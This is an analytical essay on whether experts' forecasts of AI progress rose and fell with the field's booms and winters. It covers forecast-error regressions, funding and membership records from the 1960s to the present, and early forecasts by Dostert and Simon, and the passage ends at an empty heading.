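# AI summers and winters: did expert expectations rise and fall with the field's fortunes?

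## What would it mean for expert expectations to rise and fall with the field's fortunes?

Histories of artificial intelligence (AI) commonly divide the field's past into AI summers, when money, staff and attention for research grow, and AI winters, when money and attention fall sharply. They also tend to describe experts as promising too much in the summers and expecting too little in the winters.

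The usual story begins with a 1955 workshop proposal that gave the field its name. Several of the founders thought machines might match people within a few decades, and most of them worked on symbolic AI, which programs explicit rules and symbols. Results fell short, and in the early 1970s the American and British governments cut support, although *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column in Communications of the ACM, disputes that a winter followed. Money returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to a narrow task such as diagnosing blood infections. That market collapsed at the end of the decade, and *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a later column in the same magazine, describes a two-decade slump that followed. The revival from 2012 came from neural networks, programs made of simple connected units that learn from examples. Deep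 learning uses many layers of these units.

*Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) compares this history to the "hype cycle", a general model that the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. In the model, excitement about a technology spreads from person to person, climbs to a peak of inflated expectations and drops once the technology's limits become clear. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had encountered the view that AI has repeatedly been overhyped and that current projections are therefore probably too optimistic as well. That inference works only if past forecasts erred in a direction that a reader could have known at the time.

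### Three claims of increasing strength

Expectations are *procyclical* if they are more optimistic in booms and more pessimistic in slumps. Three measures help test for this. The *forecast horizon* is the number of years from when a forecast is made to the date it names. The *forecast error* is the date an event happened minus the date forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too early, or too optimistic. The *horizon ratio* is the number of years the event took, counted from when the forecast was made, divided by the forecast horizon. It is above 1 when the forecast was too early, and it measures a miss relative to the horizon, since missing by eight years is a large error for an eight-year forecast but a modest one for a forty-year forecast.

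The weakest claim is that experts' forecast horizons, the time between a forecast and the date it names, are shorter in booms than in slumps. Anyone with a set of dated forecasts can check this, even if none of the predicted events has happened yet.

A stronger claim is that experts' errors are positive in booms (their predictions are too early) and negative in slumps (too late). This does not follow from the claim about horizons. Experts could be too early in both booms and slumps, but less so in slumps. Their horizons would then lengthen and shorten with the cycle while their errors stayed positive.

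The strongest claim is that a change in an expert's forecast predicts the error of the new forecast, so that a reader could correct it in advance. Revisions are more useful for this than knowing whether the field is in a summer or a winter, because a revision is visible on the day the expert makes it, while people often label the period only afterwards, and then disagree. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser quotes, thought of roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", a span that includes most of the supposed first winter.

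Economists have a standard test of this kind. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, related the errors of economic forecasts to the latest revisions of those forecasts. Written for dates, their regression is:

error = a + b × revision

The revision is the new forecast date minus the old one, and the error is the date of the event minus the new forecast date. The constant a is any bias that does not depend on the revision. The coefficient b is the number of years of error associated with each year of revision.

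Suppose a is 0 and an expert moves a forecast from 2040 to 2030, a revision of −10. If b is −0.5, the expected error is +5, so the event will arrive in 2035 on average. The expert overreacted, moving the date by ten years when the evidence justified five. If b is +0.5, the expected error is −5, so the event will arrive in 2025 on average. The expert underreacted and should have moved the date by fifteen years. A negative b still means overreaction and a positive b underreaction when the expert moves the date later. If b is 0, the revision does not help predict the error.

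The usual story implies a b below 0: experts bring their dates too far forward in a boom and push them too far back in a slump. Slow learning has the opposite effect. The 2010 working-paper version by Coibion and Gorodnichenko shows why, with a model in which a share λ of forecasters receive no new information in a given period and repeat what they said before. The average forecast is then a mixture:

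new average = (1 − λ) × informed forecast + λ × old average

Rearranging gives the distance that the average still has to travel:

informed forecast − new average = λ/(1 − λ) × (new average − old average)

The informed forecast's error is unpredictable, so b equals λ/(1 − λ), which is never negative. If half the group is out of date, b is 1, and for each year the average forecast has moved, we should expect it to move another year in the same direction. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual economic forecasters typically overreact while their average forecast underreacts, so a result for individual AI experts may not hold for a survey average.

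### A worked example

Suppose an expert forecasts in 1984, during a boom, that an event will happen in 1992, and it actually happens in 2000. The horizon is 8 years, the error is +8 and the horizon ratio is 16/8, or 2. In 1992, during a slump, the same expert forecasts the event for 2010. The horizon is then 18 years, the error is −10 and the ratio is 8/18, or 0.44. The expert was too hopeful in the boom and too gloomy in the slump, which fits the usual story. The expert revised the forecast by +18 years and the error that followed was −10, which suggests overreaction.

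If the event had come in 2010, the slump forecast would have been exactly right, and the two forecasts would show that the expert was badly wrong in the boom and learned from it. If it had come in 2020, even the slump forecast would have been too optimistic.

| Event arrives | Error of the 1984 forecast (ratio) | Error of the 1992 forecast (ratio) | Verdict on the revision of +18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
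| 2000 | +8 (2.00) | −10 (0.44) | too large: overreaction |
| 2010 | +18 (3.25) | 0 (1.00) | the right size |
| 2020 | +28 (4.50) | +10 (1.56) | too small: underreaction |

The claim about horizons is true in every row because the expert gave a horizon of 8 years in the boom and 18 in the slump, regardless of what happened later. The claim about errors is true only in the top row. One revision and one error are not enough to determine both a and b in the regression, so the verdicts in the last column are based on the assumption that a is 0.

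Any new forecast by the expert of 1992 also had to name a later year, because the old date had passed without the event happening. When forecast dates move later after a boom, part of the shift happens simply because earlier dates have passed.

### Why expectations can properly move with the cycle

AI's booms and winters have often brought new evidence, and an expert whose forecast never changed would be ignoring it. In the 1970s, researchers applied new mathematical methods to the central problems of AI and found that most were fundamentally hard, with known methods taking impossibly long on larger cases. In the 1980s, companies that had bought expert systems found they had to hire new experts to maintain the rules. Even *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), which models booms and busts as a product of hype and investment, acknowledges that past winters also came from crises in the field's ideas.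 A researcher who lengthened a forecast for such reasons was being sensible.

Changes in funding can also give experts a reason to revise their forecasts. In 1973 the US Congress barred the Defense Department's research agency from funding work without a direct military use, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Yet a laboratory that loses staff and computers will probably work more slowly, so an expert could reasonably expect results to take longer after such a cut. Expectations that rise and fall with the field's fortunes are at fault only to the extent that they move more than the news justifies.

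Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show how much a person's probabilities should move on average. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability the person gives to an event, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. If the person updates by the rules of probability, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For example, suppose someone watches two fair coin tosses and estimates the probability that both will be heads. At the start, p is 1/4 and the uncertainty is 3/16. After both tosses the uncertainty is zero, and the average movement over the four possible sequences is also 3/16. If a person keeps changing their mind without becoming surer, there is therefore reason to doubt that they are updating by these rules.

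This check does not work for forecast dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any series of expected values, however erratic, there is some process under which a rational person would very probably produce it. An expert who says 1992, then 2010, then 2000 may have thought all along that the event could fall anywhere within a century. Judging the swings would require knowing how wide a range of dates the expert considered possible and how likely each was, and few AI forecasters have reported this.

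Even if b clearly differs from 0, experts did not necessarily reason badly. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024) show in *Learning about the Long Run* that forecasters can update rationally and still make predictable errors, because they do not know how the process they are forecasting works. In simulations from the 2021 working paper version, the errors went in either direction depending on the forecasters' initial beliefs, and the forecasters were still far from the truth after 70 years of learning, which is about the age of AI as a field.

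### Obstacles to a test

The cycle has had few turning points: before the present boom, at most two booms had ended, and only one if the 1970s do not count as a winter. A hundred forecasts from the same boom add less evidence than their number suggests, because the forecasters were responding to much the same news. The lack of evidence is most serious for anyone who hopes to correct forecasts in advance. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, argue that a pattern in errors counts against rational expectations only if it predicts errors outside the data used to find it, and they report that regressions in the economic literature often fail this test. A reader in 1992 could have estimated b only from forecasts that had come due by then.

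Many forecasts are also unresolved, meaning that the predicted event has not clearly happened, so their error is only partly known. In 1962 the mathematician I.J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978. By 1970, as Muehlhauser documents, Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities, in about 1994, give or take ten years. No machine has clearly met that definition by late 2026, so the error of the later forecast is at least +32 years. If the two forecasts count as being about the same event, Good was right to move the date 16 years later but should have moved it further. For a forecast made in 1990 that names 2040, we don't yet know whether the date is too early or too late. Scoring only the events that have happened would leave out the forecasts with the largest positive errors and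 make experts look less hasty than they were.

Other forecasts can never be resolved because their wording is too vague. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives the example of a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. Imprecise dates also distort the regression, because the new forecast date is used to calculate both the revision and the error. If an expert says 2015 but means about 2010, the revision is five years too high and the error five years too low, which pushes b downwards although nobody has overreacted. This problem may be worse for AI forecasts because they often look decades ahead. In *Noise in Expectations*, de Silva and Thesmar (2024) found that noise in analysts' forecasts of company earnings grows strongly with the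 horizon, and that this growth alone can reverse the sign of b at longer horizons.

The remaining obstacle is selection bias, because the surviving forecasts are not typical of what experts believed. Most early AI publications did not indicate how fast their authors expected the field to advance. The search that produced the collection Muehlhauser examined found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, a period that covers most of the expert-systems cycle. AI Impacts, in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, argues that people are more likely to state and publicise early dates than late ones, and estimates that this shifts the median by less than a decade. People who already expect fast progress are also more likely to enter the field, which AI Impacts, in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, thinks could shift predictions by roughly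 decades. A constant bias would mostly affect a, not b. A bias that varies with the field's fortunes is a bigger problem, because if optimists publish in booms and fall silent in slumps, the record will look procyclical even if no one has changed their mind.

### Expectations about what?

"Expectations about AI" can refer to at least four things, and in the early 1980s they differed. Expectations about products were high, and companies were buying expert systems and forming AI groups. Expectations about human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, seem to have played a small part in the excitement. Muehlhauser concludes that the hype was mainly about narrow commercial programs.

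Expectations about one method could be low in the middle of the boom. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed learning programs that start from a random network, the ancestors of today's deep learning, in two sentences. Expectations about funding could be gloomy too. In 1984, when funding was plentiful, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described to a conference panel a worst case in which the start-ups fail and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. He was worried about a backlash against inflated promises, and a researcher could share that worry whatever they thought about when machines would match people.

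## When did money and people flow into AI, and when did they leave?

Much of the story of AI's booms and winters comes from people who worked at a few famous laboratories. The historian Thomas Haigh points out in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that any cut in military funding hit these laboratories hardest. Their researchers were also the most likely to give keynote speeches, write memoirs and shape how the field's history is remembered. Budgets, staff counts, membership lists and sales figures give a firmer basis for dating the cycle, although each covers only part of the field.

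### Military money in the 1960s

The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field, and the Air Force and Navy then funded modest projects at a few institutions. Funding expanded in 1962, when the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened an office for computing research. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, credits that office with turning a handful of small AI projects into a large and prominent field.

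ARPA funded a few well-connected groups without competitive review or demands for specific results. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a project on sharing one computer among many users received $2.3 million a year, and about a third of that, roughly $770,000, went to AI. Stanford became another major centre. Carnegie Mellon University had relied on the Air Force and Navy but was receiving substantial ARPA money by the 1970s. According to Haigh, ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of that money went to MIT and Stanford.

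Stanford's AI laboratory grew from six people in June 1963 to 15 in January 1965, just over 100 in early 1968 and 128 in June 1973, according to *The First Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence Research at Stanford* (Earnest, 1973). Growth was much slower after early 1968, but the laboratory had not begun to shrink by the middle of 1973. It spent $9.2 million of ARPA money over the ten years, about 43% of it on staff and 26% on computer equipment.

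### Three events that histories blame for a first winter

Machine translation, a favourite of military sponsors, was the first area to lose funding. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the CIA asked a scientific panel, ALPAC, to investigate progress in machine translation. Its 1966 report was damning, and American funding for it dried up. The cut affected only this application, and ARPA was still expanding its AI laboratories. Stanford's grew from 15 people to more than 100 between 1965 and 1968.

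The second event was an amendment that Senator Mike Mansfield attached to a defence bill during the Vietnam War. It limited the Defense Department to basic research of direct and apparent use to specific military functions. Haigh dates this restriction to 1973, but the National Research Council identifies it as part of an act of 19 November 1969, which is the better documented date. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history of a later ARPA programme, Congress repealed the amendment the following year, but the Defense Department had already changed its policies to comply and left them in place. In 1972 Congress renamed ARPA as DARPA, adding a D for Defense as a reminder of its purpose.

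The amendment changed the kind of work the military could easily support. Some of the Defense Department's basic research in computer science moved to the NSF, a civilian agency. Lawrence Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office at the time, recalled that the amendment brought considerable paperwork and forced the office to add development projects to defend the whole programme. Roberts had also given AI its own budget line, which exposed it to closer scrutiny.

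The third event was a survey of AI in 1973 by Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for the Science Research Council, which funded British university research. According to Haigh, the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country. Lighthill approved of practical work on industrial automation and of computer studies of the brain, but he opposed funding ambitious projects that tried to combine the two in a new science of machine intelligence. He was especially critical of robotics.

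It is unclear how far the damage spread beyond Edinburgh. The usual account is that Lighthill's report caused British support to collapse and led funders abroad to ask harder questions. The US Defense Department responded by setting up a panel that included several leading AI researchers to assess ARPA's programme. ARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract laboratory that had committed heavily to a mobile robot. But Saul Amarel, who later headed ARPA's computing office, maintained that Lighthill's report "didn't affect this country".

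None of these three events was a decision to cut American AI research as a whole. Only the amounts the main laboratories received can show whether they lost money.

### What the leading laboratories lost

Historians disagree about how much ARPA cut AI funding in the early 1970s. According to an article in Technology's Stories, the agency began to cut it as the decade opened, once it was clear that the pioneers could not keep their promises. The National Research Council writes that the flow of money to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much", although ARPA demanded more interim reports and more tangible results.

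Stanford's figures favour the second account, at least up to 1974. *Proposal for Continuation of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project* (McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues, 1969) asked ARPA for $1,975,859 over eighteen months from January 1970, or about $1.32 million a year. This covered both the main AI project and a smaller one on programs that reason about chemistry. *Recent Research in Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Programming, and Network Protocols* (Earnest, 1974) records that ARPA budgeted $1.25 million for the main project and $200,000 for the smaller one, by then budgeted separately, for the year from July 1973. The total of $1.45 million is about 10% above the yearly amount requested in 1969, but American prices had risen by roughly a fifth, so the money probably bought somewhat less than Stanford had hoped for. The comparison doesn't show how much of the 1969 request ARPA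 granted.

ARPA's tone had changed by the summer of 1975. Russell (1975), then deputy head of the agency's computing office, told John McCarthy, the laboratory's founder, that Stanford was asking for considerably more in its new proposal than ARPA had budgeted. Headquarters was also unwilling to spend so much on formal reasoning, the study of how to express knowledge and proofs in logic, because it had little to do with defence problems.

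In a letter from a file dated March 1977, McCarthy (1977) wrote that ARPA had cut the proposed budget for his group's work on basic AI, formal reasoning and the mathematical theory of computation from $566,000 to $200,000, a reduction of 65%. He proposed that ARPA pay $300,000 while the group sought the rest elsewhere, and warned that without the extra $100,000 the group would have to reduce its work in July. In January 1978 he and a colleague applied to the NSF (McCarthy 1978, in *Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL)*). The letter shows that a leading AI group could no longer count on its main sponsor, but not how far its spending fell from one year to the next, because the $566,000 was a request and covered only part of the laboratory's work.

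Events at DARPA match what happened at Stanford. George Heilmeier, who became the agency's director in 1975, thought that AI researchers expected money on trust, and he refused to approve projects without concrete products and milestones. Roland and Shiman report that the computing office spent about 60% of its money on basic research and 40% on applied research at the start of the 1970s, and that these shares roughly reversed under Heilmeier while the total did not change. Funding for basic research therefore fell by about a third, even before inflation.

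DARPA's funding for speech recognition stopped completely. From 1971 the agency had spent $3 million a year on programs to understand continuous speech, more than twice its AI budget at Stanford in 1973–74. Carnegie Mellon was one of the main contractors. DARPA had planned a second five-year phase, but it ended the programme after some of its managers judged that the first had missed its goals. Researchers disputed that judgment because nobody had fixed the details of the tests in advance. DARPA did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984.

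The computing office's total budget reached its low point in 1979, then rose to $82 million by 1982. That budget also paid for computer networks and other work, so it is only a rough guide to AI funding. DARPA's total funding, adjusted for inflation, had fallen steadily from 1970 to 1976, which suggests that cuts to AI were part of a wider decline in the agency's funding. Military interest in AI continued. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, describes AI as a key priority throughout the setbacks of the 1960s and 1970s, and in 1981 a panel of civilian advisers ranked it second on a list of technologies for the Defense Department.

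### The case that there was no first winter

Haigh looks beyond the leading laboratories to the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American computing society. SIGART was the main venue for AI news in the 1970s. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years of the winter, it had 3,500. Total ACM membership grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

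Haigh's second source is Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often a phrase appears in a large collection of English books. Use of "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, supposedly a golden age, then recovered by 1970 and rose steadily through 1980. The column also gives other evidence of growth in the 1970s. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and in 1979 the field was large enough for researchers to found an independent American association.

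This evidence is a good measure of people's interest in AI, but it doesn't measure funding. Joining a special interest group costs little, and members don't need a research post or a grant. AI gained ground within the ACM, but some of SIGART's growth reflects the expansion of computing. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM, records that American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science at the start of the 1970s and 15,121 in 1980–81. The number of degrees grew by about 20% a year, only slightly slower than SIGART's growth of about 23% a year from 1973 to 1978.

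Counts of a phrase in books are an even weaker sign of the field's prosperity. A book attacking AI adds to the count as much as one praising it, and several attacks appeared in these years. Books also take time to publish, so the count can lag behind a change of mood.

The two bodies of evidence are compatible because they describe different people. SIGART's bulletin described the field as a few highly visible sites with major efforts, many sites with fewer workers, and a scattering of interested researchers in other fields. A cut at the visible sites could coincide with growth everywhere else, and those sites could still remain the main influence on the field's ideas. Five of the nine invited papers at the 1977 conference came from Dartmouth participants and their former students, and a sixth came from a student of one of those students. MIT, Stanford, SRI and Carnegie Mellon still dominated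 the programme.

That matters for any test of expectations, because if most published forecasts came from people at the leading laboratories, their own budgets may have influenced them more than SIGART's membership did. Someone making a forecast at Stanford in 1977, for example, worked at a laboratory that was short of money even though the field was growing.

Nils Nilsson recalled a boom from roughly 1975 to 1985, which is harder to reconcile with the budgets because Heilmeier took over DARPA in 1975. Nilsson was also a researcher at SRI, one of the laboratories that lost robotics money. The most likely explanation is that he was thinking of the field's activity and results. Expert systems were already fashionable among researchers by the late 1970s, before companies began to buy them.

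If an AI winter requires a sharp fall in both money and attention, the United States did not have one in the 1970s. Attention grew throughout the decade. Funding for basic research at the leading laboratories tightened, most clearly between 1975 and 1979, later than the 1973 or 1974 given in popular accounts. Britain may have had a real winter after the Lighthill report, but the evidence is thinner.

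### The boom of the 1980s

Governments began funding AI again in the early 1980s, largely in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national programme of advanced computer research. Britain launched the Alvey programme and the European Community launched ESPRIT. The United States responded with both public and private efforts.

Federal agencies had been spending $27 million to $35 million a year on AI, according to *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1985). DARPA supplied $15 million to $20 million of this and the NSF $5 million to $6 million, and the amounts had been steady for several years. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year programme in machine intelligence with military applications. Its planned budget was $50 million for 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for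 1986. Roland and Shiman put the extra spending at $1 billion between 1983 and 1993.

The National Research Council reproduces a set of federal totals for AI research, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Without Strategic Computing | With Strategic Computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 56.6 | 105.6 |
| 1985 | 94.1 | 157.1 |
| 1986 | 136 | 252 |
| 1987 | 165 | 257 |
| 1988 | 159 | 274 |

Funding more than doubles in four years in both columns, so it clearly rose, but the amounts are less certain. The 1984 figure without Strategic Computing is well above the $27 million to $35 million that the Office of Technology Assessment gives for the years just before, and some of that jump probably comes from a broader definition of AI. The two columns differ by $49 million in 1984, almost all of Strategic Computing's planned budget for that year. The programme also paid for chip production and new computer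 designs, so the right-hand column overstates what went to AI itself.

In the 1960s ARPA had mainly supported a few universities, but about 60% of Strategic Computing's funds went to industry. More than 20 of its 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies.

Private spending on AI started low. Market researchers estimated 1983 sales of AI products at $66 million to $75 million, using a definition that many experts thought too broad. The most distinctive product was the Lisp machine, an expensive computer designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI. The Office of Technology Assessment valued the Lisp machine market at about $50 million and cited another estimate of $35 million for machine vision. Together, these two figures exceed the estimated total for all AI products, so the estimates must be based on different definitions. At least one seller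 of Lisp machines made nearly half its sales to customers who were not necessarily working on AI.

Venture capitalists had put at least $16 million into expert-system companies by late 1983, and at least a dozen AI firms had started within a few years. The pace then quickened, and Peter Hart, who left an industrial AI laboratory to found one such company, remembered that a new firm seemed to appear every week.

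American companies also pooled their research in the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium formed in response to Japanese competition. Its best-known AI project was Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge for a computer. Haigh reports that Cyc had 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. That would be nearly five times total federal spending on AI in 1984, including Strategic Computing. MCC devoted only part of its effort to AI, so the figure may be for the whole consortium and is best treated as an upper limit on Cyc's funding.

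### The winter after 1987

Different parts of AI began to decline at different times. Another of Haigh's columns, *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and then dropped sharply. Federal AI funding was still rising in 1988 if Strategic Computing is included. Without it, the total fell from $165 million in 1987 to $159 million in 1988, and DARPA's funding for basic AI research fell from $44 million to $36 million. At the end of 1987, DARPA also abandoned its flagship project to build a self-driving military vehicle, and it later shifted its computing money towards powerful machines for numerical work. It is therefore unclear whether forecasts from 1986 to 1988 belong to the summer or the winter.

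The market for Lisp machines collapsed most completely. Cheaper general-purpose workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems, improved quickly until there was no reason to buy specialised ones. Expert-system software could run on the cheaper machines, but customers had begun to doubt its flexibility, and it was expensive to maintain. The computer maker DEC, which owned the most famous expert systems, had 59 technical staff maintaining them by 1989. Sales slumped, and investors stopped funding start-ups.

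Senator observes in *Implications for AI Research* that AI busts have hit research funding as well as commercial investment. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its basic AI research, fell 37%, from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. That budget also covered other subjects, such as microelectronics, and DARPA was spending on AI elsewhere, including roughly $60 million in 1995 on a more applied programme in intelligent systems and software. Grants for AI became harder to win, which left fewer openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

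Conference attendance reached its lowest point around 1999 and had fully recovered by the early 2010s. Mentions of AI in books surged in the 1980s, when the phrase "expert systems" became as common as "artificial intelligence", and then fell. By 2010 they were less than a third as frequent as at their peak and were still declining.

Attendance and mentions diverged after 1999 largely because researchers used other names for their work. Those who worked on neural networks usually called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition, partly because the AI label had become an embarrassment. IBM's successful work on speech recognition was not called AI either. Counting the phrase "artificial intelligence" therefore exaggerates the decline in the research that later produced the revival. Attendance is also an imperfect measure, because the date of the recovery depends on which conferences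 are counted. Two general conferences had once dominated, but the recovered total was spread over about a dozen, on subjects such as robots and computer vision.

Some parts of AI shrank little or even grew. Haigh has seen no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left for other subjects in large numbers. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. American patents in AI and related fields increased from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, partly because the rules on patenting algorithms changed.

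The commercial AI market was still larger than at the start of the boom. A 1997 review cited by the National Research Council put North American sales of expert systems at roughly $250 million a year, or about 70% of that market. That implies a total near $360 million, around five times the estimate for 1983. It was a severe disappointment nonetheless, because two forecasts from the early 1980s were for sales of $2.5 billion to $8.5 billion by the early 1990s. Companies that had hired and borrowed in expectation of such sales could fail even though the market had grown.

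The winter was real, and it hit companies, conferences and new research grants hardest. It is hard to put a single number on its size because no one data series covers money or staff from the peak to the trough.

### The present boom

In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and this and similar victories set off a rush of investment in machine learning. According to Haigh, the new boom at first resembled the expert-systems boom and eventually outgrew it. The main neural-network conference began in 1987 as a small rival to the established AI meetings. By the 2010s it was much larger than the American AI association's conference. Companies then revived the label "artificial intelligence", which came to refer mainly to deep learning and to systems that generate text and images. As of late 2026, the boom continues.

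### Periods for comparing forecasts

The table below divides the record into periods. Evidence is strong where separate records agree on the direction of change, even if they disagree about its size. Most boundaries could move by a year or two.

| Period | Phase | Main indicators | Direction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962–1969 | Summer | ARPA grants; Stanford staff, 6 to over 100 by 1968 | Up, except machine translation after 1966 | Strong for the leading US laboratories |
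| 1970–1974 | No clear phase | Stanford's ARPA budget; SIGART membership | Budget roughly level, with more conditions; membership up | Moderate |
| 1975–1979, US | Disputed | DARPA basic research; SIGART membership; mentions in books | Money down at leading laboratories; membership and mentions up | Moderate for money, strong for attention |
| 1973 to about 1980, Britain | Possible winter | Support for the Edinburgh laboratory | Down at Edinburgh; unclear elsewhere | Weak |
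| 1980–1985 | Summer | DARPA computing budget; federal AI funding; start-ups | Up | Strong |
| 1986–1988 | Turning point | Conference attendance; federal AI funding | Attendance down from 1986; funding up, then mixed | Moderate |
| 1989–1999 | Winter | Attendance; Lisp-machine market; DARPA information sciences; mentions | Down | Strong on direction, weak on size |
| 2000–2011 | Partial recovery | Attendance; mentions | Attendance up; mentions down | Moderate |
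| 2012–2026 | Summer | Investment; size of machine-learning conferences | Up | Strong |

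## What did experts expect before the cuts of the early 1970s?

The best-known early forecasts date from 1954 to 1970, and several predate the boom in American AI funding that began in 1962. Later writers often treat a handful of quotations as evidence of the whole field's mood. Some of these quotations read differently in context, and the most extreme one may have been invented.

### Translation within five years

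In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer in New York that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and its makers had chosen sentences to suit it. Léon Dostert, the linguist who led Georgetown's side of the project, thought that within five years, or perhaps three, machines might well be translating several languages in important fields.

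The Canadian program METEO was an early success of that kind. It began translating weather bulletins from English into French in 1977, but it covered only that narrow subject and those two languages. Even if METEO counts, Dostert's five-year forecast was 18 years too early, with a horizon ratio of 4.6.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was the first full-time researcher on machine translation, at MIT, but later turned against its main goal. In a 1960 survey of the field, he asked how a computer could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for a toy box. A reader knows that the pen is a playpen because toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens. No dictionary or grammar contains that fact, and Bar-Hillel thought it absurd to expect anyone to give a machine an encyclopedia of all such facts. He advised researchers to aim for rough drafts that people would correct.

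Experience soon supported this advice. American funding for machine translation largely ended after the ALPAC report of 1966. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, called the interpretation of language a "graveyard" of well-financed projects, and blamed the assumption that a machine could translate without understanding the subject. Michie used an example from the AI researcher Terry Winograd, in which working out who "they" are takes knowledge of politics. If councilmen refuse some women a permit because "they" feared violence, "they" are the councilmen, but if the reason is that "they" advocated revolution, "they" are the women.

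But Bar-Hillel had gone further and claimed that no imaginable program could work out which kind of pen the sentence meant. His claim held for the next few decades, but neural networks trained on large collections of text now do this routinely.

### Simon's forecasts for 1967

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist who had created one of the first AI programs with Allen Newell and Clifford Shaw, gave the Operations Research Society of America four forecasts for the next ten years. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and another would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The fourth forecast, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote it, was that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about computer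 programs.

Retellings of the chess forecast differ in ways that affect its score. Some date it to 1958, when Simon and Newell published the lecture, but Simon placed it at the society's 1957 meeting in an exchange of emails (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). The encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* gives a much weaker version, that a computer would beat a grandmaster. The program Deep Thought did that in 1988, when it beat Bent Larsen, nine years before IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Simon's actual forecast has an error of +30 years and a horizon ratio of 4, a factor he acknowledged.

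The theorem took about as long. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve since the 1930s. If this counts as an important new theorem, the error is +29 years and the ratio is 3.9. But a person had posed the conjecture, so a strict reading of "discover" would give a later date. The psychology forecast was plainly false in 1967, and no later date fits it. Whether the music forecast came true depends on which critics count.

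Simon based his predictions on recent results and the speed of research at the time, according to a mailing-list post, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*. He was judging that speed from about two years of work with very few programs. ARPA's computing office did not exist yet, so the speed did not come from a funding boom.

The journal that had printed the lecture soon published a *Letter to the Editor* with a rule for anyone who wanted to become an honoured prophet: "Never make negative predictions." Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) identifies the letter's writer as the RAND mathematician Richard Bellman. The joke points to one source of the selection bias in the surviving forecasts.

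### Simon on machines and work

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that this was a forecast of human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. Simon named some kinds of problem solving, face-to-face services, and work in rough physical surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment.

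Comparative advantage depends on relative productivity. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 memos or dig 10 metres of trench, while a person can write one memo or dig one metre. The machine is better at both, but it gives up ten memos for every metre it digs, while the person gives up only one. It therefore makes sense for the machine to write and the person to dig. This is how people can keep their jobs even when machines outperform them at everything.

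The passage describes Simon's expectations for employment, but it does not weaken the claim about what machines would be able to do. He made similar predictions in other statements from 1960, which Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM. Simon expected that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation. Within a decade, he predicted, they would duplicate the brain's capacity for solving problems and handling information. He also expected that more people would push wheelbarrows and fewer would be scientists or executives.

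As a forecast of human-level AI for 1980, the 1960 statement was at least 46 years too early, because machines still cannot do all human work in late 2026. Its horizon ratio is at least 3.3. Simon's guess about the order of events has been more accurate so far, since programs now do much office work while rough manual jobs have proved harder to automate.

### Minsky and Good

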